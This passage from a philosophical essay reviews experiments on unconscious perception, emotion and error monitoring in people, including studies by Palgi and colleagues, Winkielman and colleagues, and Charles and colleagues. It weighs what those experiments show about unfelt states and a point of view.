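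Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025), again including Mudrik, ran a simpler test in *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*. They showed people pairs of objects that belong together, such as a camera and a tripod, or pairs that don't, such as fireworks and chewing gum. People then had to say whether the objects in a second, visible pair were related. The 12 people who could see the first pair took 1,419 milliseconds on average to answer when both pairs were related or both unrelated, and 1,583 when only one pair was related. Another 25 people saw the first pair too briefly to notice it, and averaged 1,415 and 1,414 milliseconds. Their data were about 34 times more likely if the match between the pairs had no effect than if it had one.

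People's responses might be too crude a measure, so Palgi and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, including the N400, a signal that differs between things that fit together and things that don't. It differed when people could see the pairs. An experiment with 24 people who couldn't see them gave an unclear result. The researchers then made the test more favourable to unconscious processing, with weaker masking, the most strongly related pairs and 45 people, and still found no difference in the N400. These people guessed whether the objects were related very slightly better than chance (d′ = 0.12), which leaves some doubt, but nothing in their recorded brain activity supported this effect.

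People do integrate some information unconsciously. To represent a surface's colour under changing light, the visual system has to combine information about the surface with information about the lighting, and Norman and colleagues found that it does so even for patches that viewers don't detect. Palgi and colleagues also think it plausible that people process single objects without awareness, though the evidence is mixed. There is no convincing evidence that people unconsciously work out how one object relates to another.

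"Integrated" also has a technical meaning in Tononi's theory, which implies that some integrated information is unconscious. These experiments don't test that implication because they don't measure integrated information in the technical sense.

Jonkisz's premise that not all information is conscious doesn't depend on unconscious integration. A lack of unconscious integration would matter more to someone hoping to find an unconscious point of view, because a point of view normally takes in several things at once and how they are related, as when a woman sees that the cup is in front of the kettle. An isolated response to a colour looks more like an event in a person who has a point of view than like a second, unfelt point of view.

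### Unseen smiles and unseen mistakes

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) looked for an emotional reaction that people didn't feel. They showed people happy or angry faces for about a sixtieth of a second, each followed at once by a neutral face that hid it. People only had to say whether the visible face was a man's or a woman's. Afterwards they could pour themselves a fruit-flavoured drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after hidden happy faces than after hidden angry ones. In a second experiment, they were also willing to pay more for the drink after happy faces. They reported no change in how they felt in either experiment.

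This result depends on the claims that people did not see the emotional faces and that the faces did not change their feelings. The second claim matters more here, because a reaction to an unseen face could still be felt, just as an unnoticed smell can put someone in a good mood. A question about mood might miss a brief or very slight change in feeling. People may also have consciously wanted the drink slightly more without knowing why, and their willingness to pay more suggests that something of this kind reached their deliberate judgements. In that case, the unfelt state would be whatever caused the desire, not the desire itself.

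The reaction is still a better candidate for a state of the whole person than most of those in experiments on vision. It affected how much she poured and drank, and its effect depended on whether she was thirsty. Because thirst changes from hour to hour, researchers could vary it and see whether the response to the faces varied too. Phillips wanted this kind of test, which sexual preferences don't allow. But the reaction isn't much like the woman's anger at her sister, which is about something and which she might one day admit to. A thirsty man who learned about the hidden smiles could accept that they had influenced him without recognising an attitude he had overlooked.

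Neisser, who thinks unconscious emotions are felt, could say that these people felt a reaction they didn't know about, and their reports couldn't refute him.

Charles, Van Opstal, Marti and Dehaene (2013) studied whether people can detect their own mistakes about things they haven't seen. They briefly showed a digit, hid it with other symbols, and asked people to press one key if it was larger than five and another if it was smaller. People then said whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought they had made an error. The researchers recorded their brain activity during the task.

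About a tenth of a second after a mistake, the brain normally produces an electrical signal called the error-related negativity. Charles and colleagues had people respond to a digit that they sometimes didn't report seeing, and found the signal only when people said they had seen it. As the stimulus got stronger, the signal appeared abruptly when the digit became visible rather than growing gradually. Yet even when people said they had seen nothing, they judged better than chance whether they had made a mistake. Charles and colleagues proposed that people monitor themselves both consciously, by evaluating a particular response, and unconsciously, by making a rougher, statistical estimate of how likely they are to be right.

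The criterion problem applies here too, because a person who faintly saw the digit but reported seeing nothing could have used this experience both to choose a key and to judge her choice. The abrupt change in the error signal is some evidence against this, since it suggests that seen and unseen trials differ in kind. But it shows only that one process stops when people report seeing nothing, and some of the processes that continue may still be felt.

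If the second kind of monitoring is unconscious, it is closer than GY's vision to being a state about the person's own states. It resembles the estimate of reliability in the imagined version of D.F.'s brain, so it could raise the same problem for Kriegel's theory. However, the experiment doesn't show that the estimate was about the participant's *perception* of the digit. She may have judged that she was wrong because she had hesitated before pressing the key, and an onlooker who timed her could have made the same judgement.
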